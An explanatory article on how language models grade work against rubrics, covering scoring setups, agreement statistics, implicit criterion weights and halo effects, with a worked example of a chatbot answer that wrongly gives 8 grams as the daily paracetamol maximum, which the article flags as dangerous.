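# How Language Models Apply Grading Rubrics: Consistency of Standards and Balance Across Criteria

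## How a language model grades against a rubric

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists the criteria for judging a piece of work. It usually describes what work at each score level looks like, and often gives each criterion a weight. Teachers have marked essays and presentations this way for decades. Since about 2023, people have also used large language models (LLMs) to grade with rubrics. A developer sends a model the rubric and the work, and the model returns scores. A model used this way is called an LLM grader, judge or autorater. Researchers try LLM graders on student essays, AI developers use them to compare chatbots, and some developers use the scores as rewards when they train new models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of graders for a dental hygiene coaching chatbot, describes health settings where models already score replies against expert-written criteria.

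A model might not follow a rubric as written. It may let fluent prose outweigh a factual error when the rubric weights them equally. It may also fail one answer for an omission and pass another with the same omission. Either fault can be hard to notice because the score may still look plausible.

### A grading request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult with a fever can take in a day. The reply is friendly and well organised. It advises waiting at least four hours between doses, warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. But it gives the daily maximum as 8 grams. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams, and an overdose can destroy the liver.

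The rubric for this answer has four equally weighted criteria: correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. Each has a scale from 1 to 5, with level descriptions. For correctness, a 5 means no factual errors, and a 2 means the answer is wrong on the main point but right elsewhere. A careful reader might give the answer 2 for correctness, 4 for completeness, 5 for clarity and 1 for safety, which averages to 3.

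An LLM grader receives the question, the answer, one or more criteria, the level descriptions and some general instructions as text. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading framework that, by default, instructs the model to act as an expert judge, decide on a single criterion, and not let the overall quality of the work influence the verdict. For a graded criterion, the model gets a numbered list of options and is told to read them all before choosing and not to pick a middle one out of uncertainty. The software shuffles the options, because many models favour an option for its position in the list, and keeps each option's numeric value attached to it.

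The model returns a short structured record with a verdict and an explanation of one or two sentences, which should cite the submission. It can also answer that it cannot assess the criterion, for instance when an attachment is missing. Because the verdict comes before the explanation in this format, the model chooses a score before writing the reasons for it, unless it has reasoned beforehand. Rao and Callison-Burch themselves treat such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations.

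Some researchers take the score from the model's probabilities instead of its chosen answer. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a model puts 30% on a score of 3, 60% on 4 and 10% on 5, the rating is 3.8. This average keeps information about near-ties that would be lost if only the chosen score of 4 were recorded.

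Finally, ordinary software combines the criterion scores into a grade, most simply by taking a weighted average. The model does not need to do this arithmetic or be given the weights.

### One score or several, one request or several

A grader can give one overall score with all the criteria in mind, called a *holistic verdict*, or score each criterion separately, called *analytic scoring*. The paracetamol answer gets one score as a holistic verdict and four under analytic scoring.

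Analytic scoring can use one request or several. In *whole-rubric judging*, the model reads all the criteria in one request and returns a verdict on each. In *per-criterion judging*, it judges each criterion in a separate request, with no memory of the others.

| Setup | Requests for the paracetamol answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic verdict | 1 | one overall score |
| Analytic, whole-rubric judging | 1 | four scores from one reply |
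| Analytic, per-criterion judging | 4 | four scores from four replies |

Terminology varies between papers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, call whole-rubric judging "holistic", even though their judges return one verdict per criterion. Huynh and colleagues call the two analytic setups "batch" and "separate".

The choice of setup matters because a language model writes its output in order, with each piece depending on everything before it. When the model grades the whole rubric in one reply, it produces the safety score after the clarity score, so the first score can influence the second. Separate requests prevent this, but the answer's fluent prose can still influence the safety score because the model sees the answer in every request. Rao and Callison-Burch note that judging criteria one by one multiplies the number of requests by the number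 of criteria but raises the cost by far less.

### Yes-or-no and graded criteria

A *binary* criterion, such as "states a daily maximum of no more than 4 grams", is either met or unmet. A *graded* (ordinal) criterion has ordered levels, like the 1-to-5 scales above. Educators who use the term strictly reserve "rubric" for criteria with written descriptions of the levels and call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. Work on LLM graders uses "rubric" for both.

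Graders match people more often on binary criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write long research reports, compared a two-way scale with a three-way scale that allowed partial credit. Agreement with human annotators, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two options and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones. However, part of the difference comes from chance agreement. A grader guessing at random matches about half the time with two equally common labels and a third of the time with three, so a drop of this size does not by itself show that the middle level is useless.

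On graded criteria, a model can also miss by a small amount. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference level exactly in 38% to 58% of cases across the four graded criteria, and came within one level in 85% to 93%. On factual accuracy, the only binary criterion, it was right 87% of the time. A binary criterion doesn't allow near misses. For the paracetamol answer, that may be an advantage on safety, where someone has to decide whether 8 grams is acceptable, and a disadvantage on clarity, which comes in degrees.

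### Two separate faults

Suppose an LLM grader gives the paracetamol answer a holistic verdict of 4, but the careful reader's scores, weighted equally, give 3. The grader may have counted clarity for more than its 25% share. Weights of 50% on clarity, 30% on completeness and 10% each on correctness and safety would give exactly 4. A criterion's *stated weight* is the importance the rubric assigns to it, and its *implicit weight* is its actual influence on the overall verdict. If the grader used these weights, clarity had a stated weight of 25% and an implicit weight of 50%.

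The grader might also reach the same number by weighing the criteria equally but raising correctness to 4 and safety to 3 because the writing is good. With completeness at 4 and clarity at 5, the average is again 4. This is a *halo effect*, in which a general impression or the score on one criterion influences the scores on the others. Nobody can tell from the single verdict which of the two happened, but in both cases the criteria have counted unequally within one grade.

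The second fault appears only when someone compares answers. Another reply might contain the same 8-gram error and the same advice, but in clumsy sentences. It should get a lower clarity score and the same correctness score. If the grader gives the polished reply a 4 for correctness and the clumsy one a 2, it has applied two standards to one criterion. A simpler version of the fault is a failure of *repeatability*, in which the grader gives the same text a 4 one day and a 2 the next.

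Inconsistency and imbalance can occur separately. A grader that always gives clarity half the weight is consistent but unbalanced, and its users could in principle estimate the imbalance and correct for it. Another grader might weigh all criteria equally on average but apply a safety standard that changes from answer to answer. A halo effect can produce both faults, because a score that depends on style will differ between two answers with the same facts but different styles.

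### What human raters did first

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect. In "A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings" (1920), he studied how army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were correlated far more strongly than the qualities themselves plausibly are. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives the correlations for one officer who rated 137 aviation cadets (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one): 0.58 between intelligence and leadership, 0.64 between intelligence and character, and 0.51 between intelligence and physique. Thorndike judged such correlations "too high and too even", and inferred that the officers had formed a general feeling about each man and let it influence every rating.

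Inferring a halo effect from correlated scores requires an assumption about how strongly the qualities themselves are related. It is easy to assume that physique and intelligence are only weakly related, but harder to assume this of the criteria in the medical rubric. A wrong dose properly lowers both correctness and safety, so a correlation between those two scores may simply reflect accurate grading. Researchers have reported related effects in LLM judges, where it is also hard to separate halo from true correlation.

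Analytic rubrics grew out of a complaint that teachers could not agree on what a good essay was. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and had no common criteria. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to the individual reader, and most of the rest reflected five "schools of thought" among readers who valued different qualities.

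Diederich and colleagues had given the readers no guidance in order to expose those differences. Suskie (2023), who traced the history of rubrics, calls Diederich their grandfather because the five factors, the first of which was "ideas", became headings under which a teacher could mark an essay. Separate headings reveal how a reader weighs each factor and show students where a paper fell short. An analytic rubric takes longer to apply than a single overall mark because it requires several decisions instead of one.

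### Three meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has three different meanings in writing about LLM grading, and it can be high in one sense and low in the others.

*Grader coverage* is the share of the rubric's criteria that the grader checks against the work. A reply with four scores does not prove that the grader checked all four criteria. For example, a model can give a 4 for safety without comparing 8 grams with a safe limit.

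*Rubric coverage* is the share of what matters that a rubric includes. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) that a grader cannot apply a missing criterion. They had a model write rubrics for legal due diligence, the checking of documents before a deal, and compared the results with rubrics by senior professionals on four tasks. The model's full pool of candidate criteria contained 88% of what the professionals had asked for. But when the system ranked the pool without access to the professional rubrics, the top 60 criteria contained only 35%. An LLM decided which criteria were equivalent, with no human check, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between them is large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase it. A poor rubric can also make grading worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey,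 cites a result in which naively generated rubrics lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of judges from 55.6% to 42.9%.

The *coverage score* measures the work being graded. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ResearcherBench*, define it as the weighted share of binary criteria that an answer meets, which is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) gives an example with four criteria weighted 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. A report that meets all but the third scores 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. The score's accuracy depends on the judge's verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch regraded OpenAI's research system on this benchmark, it scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash, on the same reports and the same 931 criteria.

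### Measures of agreement

Most studies test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of people or other graders. The simplest measure is *exact agreement*, the share of verdicts that are identical. A grader can score well on this measure without reading the work it grades. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch found that giving every reply the same level on a criterion matched the human label 60% of the time. The three LLM judges in their main comparison matched it between 39% and 55% of the time.

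*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance. Suppose a person and an LLM grader each mark 100 medical answers as pass or fail on safety.

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Person: fail | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 = 85 answers, so exact agreement is 0.85. Yet the person passes 85% of answers and the grader 90%. If each handed out verdicts at those rates with no regard to the answers, both would say "pass" on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of them and both "fail" on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.78, and

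kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If both raters had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa is lower in this example because the verdicts are lopsided. Published results can also show a large gap between exact agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports exact agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had exact agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. The gap was smaller in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review whose author checked the models' screening of papers by hand. The human and the models agreed on 47 of 51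 papers (0.92), chance agreement was 0.57, and kappa was 0.82.

*Balanced accuracy* handles lopsided verdicts more directly. It treats one rater as the reference, calculates how often the grader is right for each of the reference's labels, and averages those rates. In the table, the grader is right on 80 of the 85 safe answers (94%) but only 5 of the 15 unsafe ones (33%), so its balanced accuracy is 0.64. A grader that passed everything would get 0.50. Graders can also be too quick to fail work, as in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). The LLM judges agreed with human experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts marked a criterion as unmet, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they marked it as met. Even the highest of these rates give a balanced accuracy of about 0.74. If most of the work were bad, such judges would still agree with the experts most of the time.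 This pattern also shows *severity*, a grader's average strictness relative to a reference.

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which suits pass-or-fail grades but not a five-point scale. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores. If a person gives correctness a 2, a grader's 3 has a weight of one and a 5 has a weight of nine. The statistic compares the total weighted disagreement with the total expected by chance, so a grader that often misses by one level can still do well. In the test on 100 chatbot conversations, naturalness had a weighted kappa of 0.72 despite exact agreement below 60%, while factual accuracy had a plain kappa of 0.64 with 87% exact agreement. These figures cannot rank the criteria because the two kinds of kappa are not on a common scale.

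*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two raters agree on the order of answers, regardless of the scores they give. It is the share of answer pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a person ranks three answers A, B, C and a grader ranks them A, C, B, two pairs match and one conflicts, so tau is 1/3. Common versions adjust for ties. Huynh and colleagues chose tau over kappa because LLM graders often compress or shift the scale compared with people. However, tau doesn't detect differences in severity, so a grader that scores every answer one point too low has a tau of 1 and an exact agreement of zero.

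*Krippendorff's alpha* measures chance-corrected agreement among any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two verdicts. A high value among several LLM graders does not show that they agree with people, because the graders can share a misreading. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) treated the two kinds of agreement as separate outcomes and found that clarifying the wording of rubrics brought the LLM judges closer to one another but no closer to the humans.

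Agreement between judges can look better or worse on the same data depending on which measure a study reports. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two LLM judges scored advice from 0 to 3 for how far it strayed from the user's goal. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.59, though their scores were within one point 93% of the time. When the scores were reduced to yes or no and one judge's labels were treated as correct, balanced accuracy was 0.75. The paper attributes the low kappa partly to an uneven spread of labels and relies on the yes-or-no figures for its main result.

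Pooling agreement scores across criteria can also hide large differences between them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three LLM judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall, but it was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help and 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's delusions.

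## How much each criterion counts in the overall verdict

A researcher can infer how a grader weighs the criteria from a large set of holistic verdicts, though not from a single one, if the grader has also scored each criterion separately. The grader's implicit weights are the ones that, when applied to the criterion scores, come closest to reproducing the verdicts.

### Estimating the weights

Suppose an LLM grader scores five replies to the paracetamol question and gives each a holistic verdict, recorded as a probability-weighted average.

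| Reply | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Safety | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polished, 8 grams | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| B: same facts as A, clumsy | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| C: polished, 4 grams | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| D: like C, but advises waiting two weeks to see a doctor | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| E: like C, but omits how much to take at a time | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.1 |

The stated weights were 0.25 for each criterion, but the weights calculated from the verdicts are different. A and B differ by 3 points on clarity and by 1.5 in the verdict, so a point of clarity is worth 0.5. C and D differ by 2 points on safety and by 0.2 in the verdict, so a point of safety is worth 0.1. Comparing C and E in the same way gives 0.3 for completeness. C scores 3 points higher than A on correctness and 4 points higher on safety, and its verdict is 0.7 higher. Safety accounts for 0.4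 of that difference, which leaves 0.3 for correctness, or 0.1 a point.

Real verdicts never fit this neatly, so researchers collect hundreds of them and fit a regression:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × clarity + b₄ × safety + error

Software chooses the values of b that make the squared errors as small as possible. The first, b₀, is a constant, and the other four are the implicit weights. The fit also yields R squared, the share of the variation in the verdicts that the criterion scores explain:

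R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their average)

The weights reproduce the verdicts on the five replies above exactly, so R² is 1. If errors made up 30% of the variation in the verdicts, R² would be 0.70. The weights would then describe a general tendency, and the other 30% could come from noise, qualities outside the rubric, or weights that change between answers.

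This method assumes the grader's criterion scores are accurate, so it can't detect errors in them. If a halo effect has inflated some of those scores and the grader then weighs all four criteria equally, the regression will return equal weights and an R² of 1, and the grader will appear faultless. Using criterion scores from human readers would avoid this problem, but the coefficients would then mix how heavily the grader counts a fault with whether it noticed the fault at all.

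### Why correlated criteria make the weights unreliable

A wrong dose lowers both correctness and safety. With only replies A, B and C, a researcher would know that the right dose adds 3 points of correctness, 4 points of safety and 0.7 to the verdict, but could not tell how much weight each criterion has. Weights of 0.1 for both would fit, since 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Weights of 0 for correctness and 0.175 for safety would also fit, as would 0.5 for correctness and −0.2 for safety, which would mean that the grader gives the less safe of two equally correct answers a higher verdict.

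In larger samples the criteria are rarely perfectly correlated, but correlation between them still makes the estimated weights less certain. When two criteria have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). That factor is 1.15 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.7 at 0.93, where a researcher would need more than seven times as many answers to regain the lost precision. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria when they averaged over four LLM judges.

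The combined influence of two correlated criteria is easier to estimate than the influence of each. In the example, every solution gives the right dose a total of 0.7 points. A regression can also attribute to a criterion the effect of something it leaves out, such as answer length, if the two tend to rise together. The best remedy is to change one quality and keep the rest the same, as in replies C and D.

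### Style and the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about implicit weights in LLM judges. The researchers used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots on 500 difficult user queries. An LLM judge compares each chatbot's answer with a baseline answer from GPT-4 on a five-step scale, and software turns the comparisons into a win rate. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to require a verdict on each of five criteria, followed by an overall verdict. The instructions set no priorities among the criteria.

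Four judges took part: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average correlations between each criterion and the overall score:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The paper concludes that judges reweight the criteria heavily, favouring style and completeness. It uses this to explain why one fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, whose answers were wordy, didactic and blandly polite, ranked above GPT-4.

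These correlations are weak evidence about weights. They appear to compare a small set of models by their aggregate scores. The rank correlation for style was exactly 1 for every judge, which is almost impossible across thousands of verdicts. The models ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Across that range, models that get more facts right also tend to write better, so a judge that ignored style could still produce overall scores that rise and fall with it.

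Even equal weights can produce a pattern much like this one. Suppose four of the criteria have correlations of 0.9 with one another, conciseness is unrelated to them, and all five vary by the same amount. If a judge averages the five, the correlation with the overall score is 0.93 for each of the four and 0.25 for conciseness. If conciseness runs slightly against the others, as it might when longer answers are more complete, its correlation falls to about 0.15. The low figure for conciseness therefore does not show that the judges gave it less weight. Safety could hardly have affected the ranking whatever its weight, because most models had nearly identical safety scores.

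Equal weights do not so easily explain the gap between style at 0.999 and correctness at 0.881, but the order of the criteria might. Style was the last of the five criteria in the instructions, so the judge wrote its style verdict immediately before its overall one. The overall verdict may have followed the style score, or the style score may have reflected an overall impression the judge had already formed. Shuffling the order of the criteria would help test this.

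### Planting faults in the answers

Feuer and colleagues (2024) also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence because they changed the answers directly. They took all of the top-scoring model's answers, altered them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge each altered set under the same instructions.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland vocabulary | 8% |
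| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude tone | 96% |

These losses are relative, so a model with a 40% win rate would fall to about 35% after the factual errors and to less than 2% after the sarcasm.

The planted faults were not equally serious, though. One of the paper's sample answers explains over several dozen lines how to build a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDF files. The "wrong" version changes only one line, reversing the advice to format data consistently, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in nearly every line. The judge's instructions called for a friendly tone, so a heavy penalty for the sarcastic version is consistent with the rubric. A fair comparison would need faults that people consider equally bad, perhaps one rude sentence against one wrong fact. It would also need errors of varying seriousness,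 since changing 4 grams to 8 in the paracetamol answer also alters a single fact but could kill someone.

The rewriting prompt said to remove helpful tips and code comments from the compressed answers, so some of the 63% may be a penalty for missing content. The size of the loss is still notable, because the judge was told that short answers typically score higher on correctness and conciseness and was warned against favouring long ones.

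The results for the bland version don't fit the paper's title neatly. The style criterion called for a varied vocabulary, yet answers rewritten to break that requirement lost only 8%, less than answers with a factual error. The rewriting appears mild in the sample, which may partly explain the small loss. But the judge was clearly not enforcing the style criterion as a whole, since it reacted far more to hostile tone than to dull wording.

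A loss of 13% also has two possible explanations. The judge may have detected the errors but given them little weight, or it may have missed many of them. Criterion scores could show which happened. If the correctness score fell sharply while the overall verdict barely moved, correctness would have a low weight. If the correctness score did not fall either, the judge missed the errors, and changing the weights would not help.

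### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

Feuer and a partly different group of co-authors returned to the benchmark in 2025 with a measure they call *schematic adherence*. It is the R² from regressing the judge's overall verdicts on its own criterion scores. They fit the regression twice, once with the scores alone and once with their squares and products added, and keep the higher R². The second version can capture interactions between criteria, such as clarity earning credit only when the facts are right.

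The results for single verdicts varied widely. The last column gives the share of criterion verdicts that the software could not extract from the judge's reply, averaged over the criteria. It shows a range where the researchers used several sets of models.

| Judge | Schematic adherence | Unreadable criterion verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 8% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 | 0.6–3% |
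| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 | 0.8–5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 | 8–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 | 13–21% |

Adding the squares and products of the criterion scores raised R² by no more than 0.04 for any judge, so simple interactions between criteria explain little of the variance that the scores alone leave unexplained. Feuer and colleagues interpret the remaining variance as the judges' failure to follow the rubric.

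Part of it may come from the instructions. Unlike the 2024 version, these told the judge to consider, before giving its verdict, how much each criterion should count for the particular task. A judge that did so would weight the criteria differently from question to question, and a single regression over all questions treats that variation as error. For example, a judge might go entirely by correctness on half of the questions and entirely by style on the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and vary equally, a single regression explains only 50% of the variance in its verdicts, even though the judge follows a clear rule every time.

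When the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, however, the same judge reaches an R² of 0.95, because the scores are so similar that it hardly matters which one it uses. If the criterion scores for single answers move together as closely as the paper's correlations suggest, varying weights cannot account for an R² of 0.10. Unreadable replies may also help explain the low R². The software recorded an unreadable verdict as a tie, which breaks the link between criteria and verdict whenever the software could read only one of them. DeepSeek-R1-32B had by far the most unreadable verdicts. But QwQ-32B had few and still had an R² below 0.5, so parsing failures don't fully explain the low values.

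The paper also applied the regression to the benchmark's final rankings, where R² rose to 0.998. It attributes this to the Elo-style rating method, which converts the comparisons into a single ranking and hides the disorder in them. Averaging would have much the same effect, since errors in hundreds of separate verdicts largely cancel. The rankings also provide few data points, with only 10 to 12 models in each set. The regression with squares and products has 21 coefficients, so it would automatically reach an R² of 1 if fitted to one set. The same averaging probably helped to produce the 0.999 for style a year earlier.

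High adherence shows that a judge's verdicts are consistent with its own criterion scores, but its weights can still be bad. In the paracetamol example, the grader that gives clarity half the weight has perfect adherence. When adherence is low, readers cannot predict a verdict from its criterion scores, and the estimated weights describe only a small part of the judge's behaviour.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the unexplained part as a bias of size √(1 − R²). That is 0.51 for a judge with an R² of 0.74 and 0.95 for one with an R² of 0.10. The paper's method shrinks the judge's scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that a measured bias rarely shifts the results by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores kept correlations of 0.61 to 0.99 with the original rankings.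 The method limits how much anyone can read into small differences, but it does not bring the judge's weights closer to the rubric's.

### Graders that used only half of the rubric

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes two LLM judges that gave a criterion an implicit weight close to zero when grading essays for a mock Thai bar examination. Three qualified examiners and 26 LLMs scored the same 15 answers, each using the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay.

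The regulation combines two criteria, whether the final answer is right and how good the reasoning is. How much a right answer counts depends on the reasoning, so the criteria have no fixed weights. A right answer earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 if the reasoning is good, but at most 1 if it is unusable. A wrong answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4.

In three of the essays the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the Civil and Commercial Code that decides the case, an exception protecting people who deal with a company in good faith. The regulation does not specify whether such an omission makes the reasoning "unusable" or leaves it "good". The examiners split:

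| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Essay 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Essay 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5.4 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, appears to have graded on the final answer alone. Its written justifications described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still placed the essay in the band for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. It averaged 6.4 over all 150 essays in the study, while the paper reports averages of 4.6 to 5.1 for the other judges. On two of the three essays, the even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano instead treated the missing citation as decisive and gave almost no credit for the correct conclusion.

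Mini's behaviour contradicts the regulation, which reserves 7 and 8 points for good reasoning. Nano's behaviour is harder to call a fault, because examiner A read the regulation the same way. Nano's inconsistency is a stronger objection. It gave 5.5 to an essay with the same omission, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with examiner A's over all 15 answers.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that judges below some level of capability base their scores on one criterion or use only a few score values. Their example of the second behavior is Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. But several other small models on the panel did neither, and one of them, Gemma 4 26B, had the second-closest agreement with the rest of the panel. The suggestion also rests on three essays and on justifications that the models may have written to fit scores they had already chosen.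 This evidence shows that a judge can drop a criterion, but it isn't enough to predict which judges will.

On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 LLMs had average scores in or near the range of examiners B and C, and none consistently matched examiner A. Where the rubric did not specify how much a missing citation should count, most models weighted it in the same direction. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with a panel of human graders will also tend to get the majority's weighting.

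### Telling the judge what matters most

If a judge supplies its own priorities when a rubric states none, stating priorities should change the verdicts. The closest test among these studies is an October 2026 experiment in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026). GPT-4.1 compared two fixed sets of answers to the 500 coding and mathematics prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, under two different sets of instructions. The benchmark's own instructions have the judge write its own answer first and then consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. The other instructions made accuracy primary and required claims, code and calculations to be right even if the competing answer was more helpful.

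The accuracy-first instructions changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 26.9% of prompts. Most of this was ordinary variation between runs. Rerunning the original instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the accuracy-first instructions changed 19.3%. These average about 20.2%, so the new instructions account for an extra 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.1). The overall score did not reveal this effect. It moved by only half a point out of 100, within the margin of error, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

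An effect of this size could have several explanations. GPT-4.1 may already have given accuracy the most weight on technical questions, where a well-written but wrong answer is of little use. It may have failed to identify the more accurate answer. Or it may have kept weighting the criteria as before, despite the instruction. The study has almost no verified answers, so it cannot show whether the changed verdicts were better. The accuracy-first version also dropped the step in which the judge writes its own answer, which alone could have changed some outcomes.

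Yorke tested other changes in the same way. Describing the task as coding assistance had a smaller effect, 3.8 points above the reruns, mostly on the mathematics prompts for which the description was wrong. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, 28.2 points, mainly because the judge called far more ties. However, that version also removed several other instructions.

In an earlier set of runs, Yorke kept the original instructions and replaced the judge. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19 percentage points more than repeating the GPT-4.1 setup did. The software and settings changed along with the model, so the two comparisons are not equally well controlled. Still, they suggest that a judge's built-in preferences can matter more than a sentence about priorities.

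### Why the weights come out unequal

One possible cause is preference training, in which developers train chatbots to produce answers that raters prefer. If raters favor warmth and fluency, a model may learn to reward them when it judges other models' answers. In a 2024 paper by Feuer and colleagues, preference training raised one evaluated model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Such training evidently produces answers that LLM judges favor. Testing whether it also makes judges favor those answers would require comparing the same judge before and after preference training, which none of the experiments above did.

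Judges may also give more weight to criteria that are easier to check. Rudeness is visible in every sentence, whereas spotting a false claim takes knowledge or calculation. This would explain the 13% loss for factual errors without assuming that judges treat facts as unimportant. It also fits the Thai results, where both lopsided judges seem to have relied on a simple check, either whether the conclusion matched the model answer or whether a particular section number appeared. These are after-the-fact interpretations. A direct test would make errors easier to find, for example by giving the judge a list of the relevant facts, and then measure whether correctness gains weight.

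Yorke's experiment bears most directly on the third possible explanation, that rubrics don't specify priorities. Its modest effect suggests that missing priorities are no more than part of the explanation, at least for GPT-4.1 on technical questions. The Thai study also supports this, since judges given a rubric without priorities mostly shared a default weighting, which must come from something other than the rubric.

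### Whether unequal weights are a fault

In their 2024 analysis, Feuer and colleagues expected a judge without stated priorities to weigh all criteria equally, though their instructions did not require this. A sensible reader gives accuracy more weight in an answer to a medical question than in a birthday poem. Equal weighting can even be worse than putting most of the weight on safety. It gives the paracetamol answer 3 out of 5, although a person who follows the advice could die.

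When a rubric states no weights, a judge model isn't necessarily wrong to count some criteria more than others. The objection has to be that it gives too much weight to the less important ones, and here the authors rely on their own judgment that a sarcastic tone is a minor flaw and a wrong answer a major one. Many people would agree in the case of medical advice, but a company whose chatbot insults its customers might not. When the rubric does state weights, departing from them can't be defended in this way, because the judge's weights then replace the ones the user chose.

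Human verdicts are a fairer standard for an LLM judge than equal weighting of the criteria. The 2024 paper compared how several benchmarks ranked eight leading models. The rankings from Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with those from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, so the judge's preferences resembled the public's. However, the public's rankings correlated more strongly with two benchmarks that have known right answers (0.65 and 0.68) than the judge's did (0.51 and 0.40). If that difference is real, people's overall verdicts reflect substance somewhat more than the judge's do, but with only eight models it could easily be due to chance.

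A more direct check would be to run the same regression on people's criterion scores and verdicts and compare the two sets of weights. This would not always yield a single set of human weights for the model to match. Examiners A and B had the same training, regulation and model answer, yet gave the same essay a 1 and a 7.

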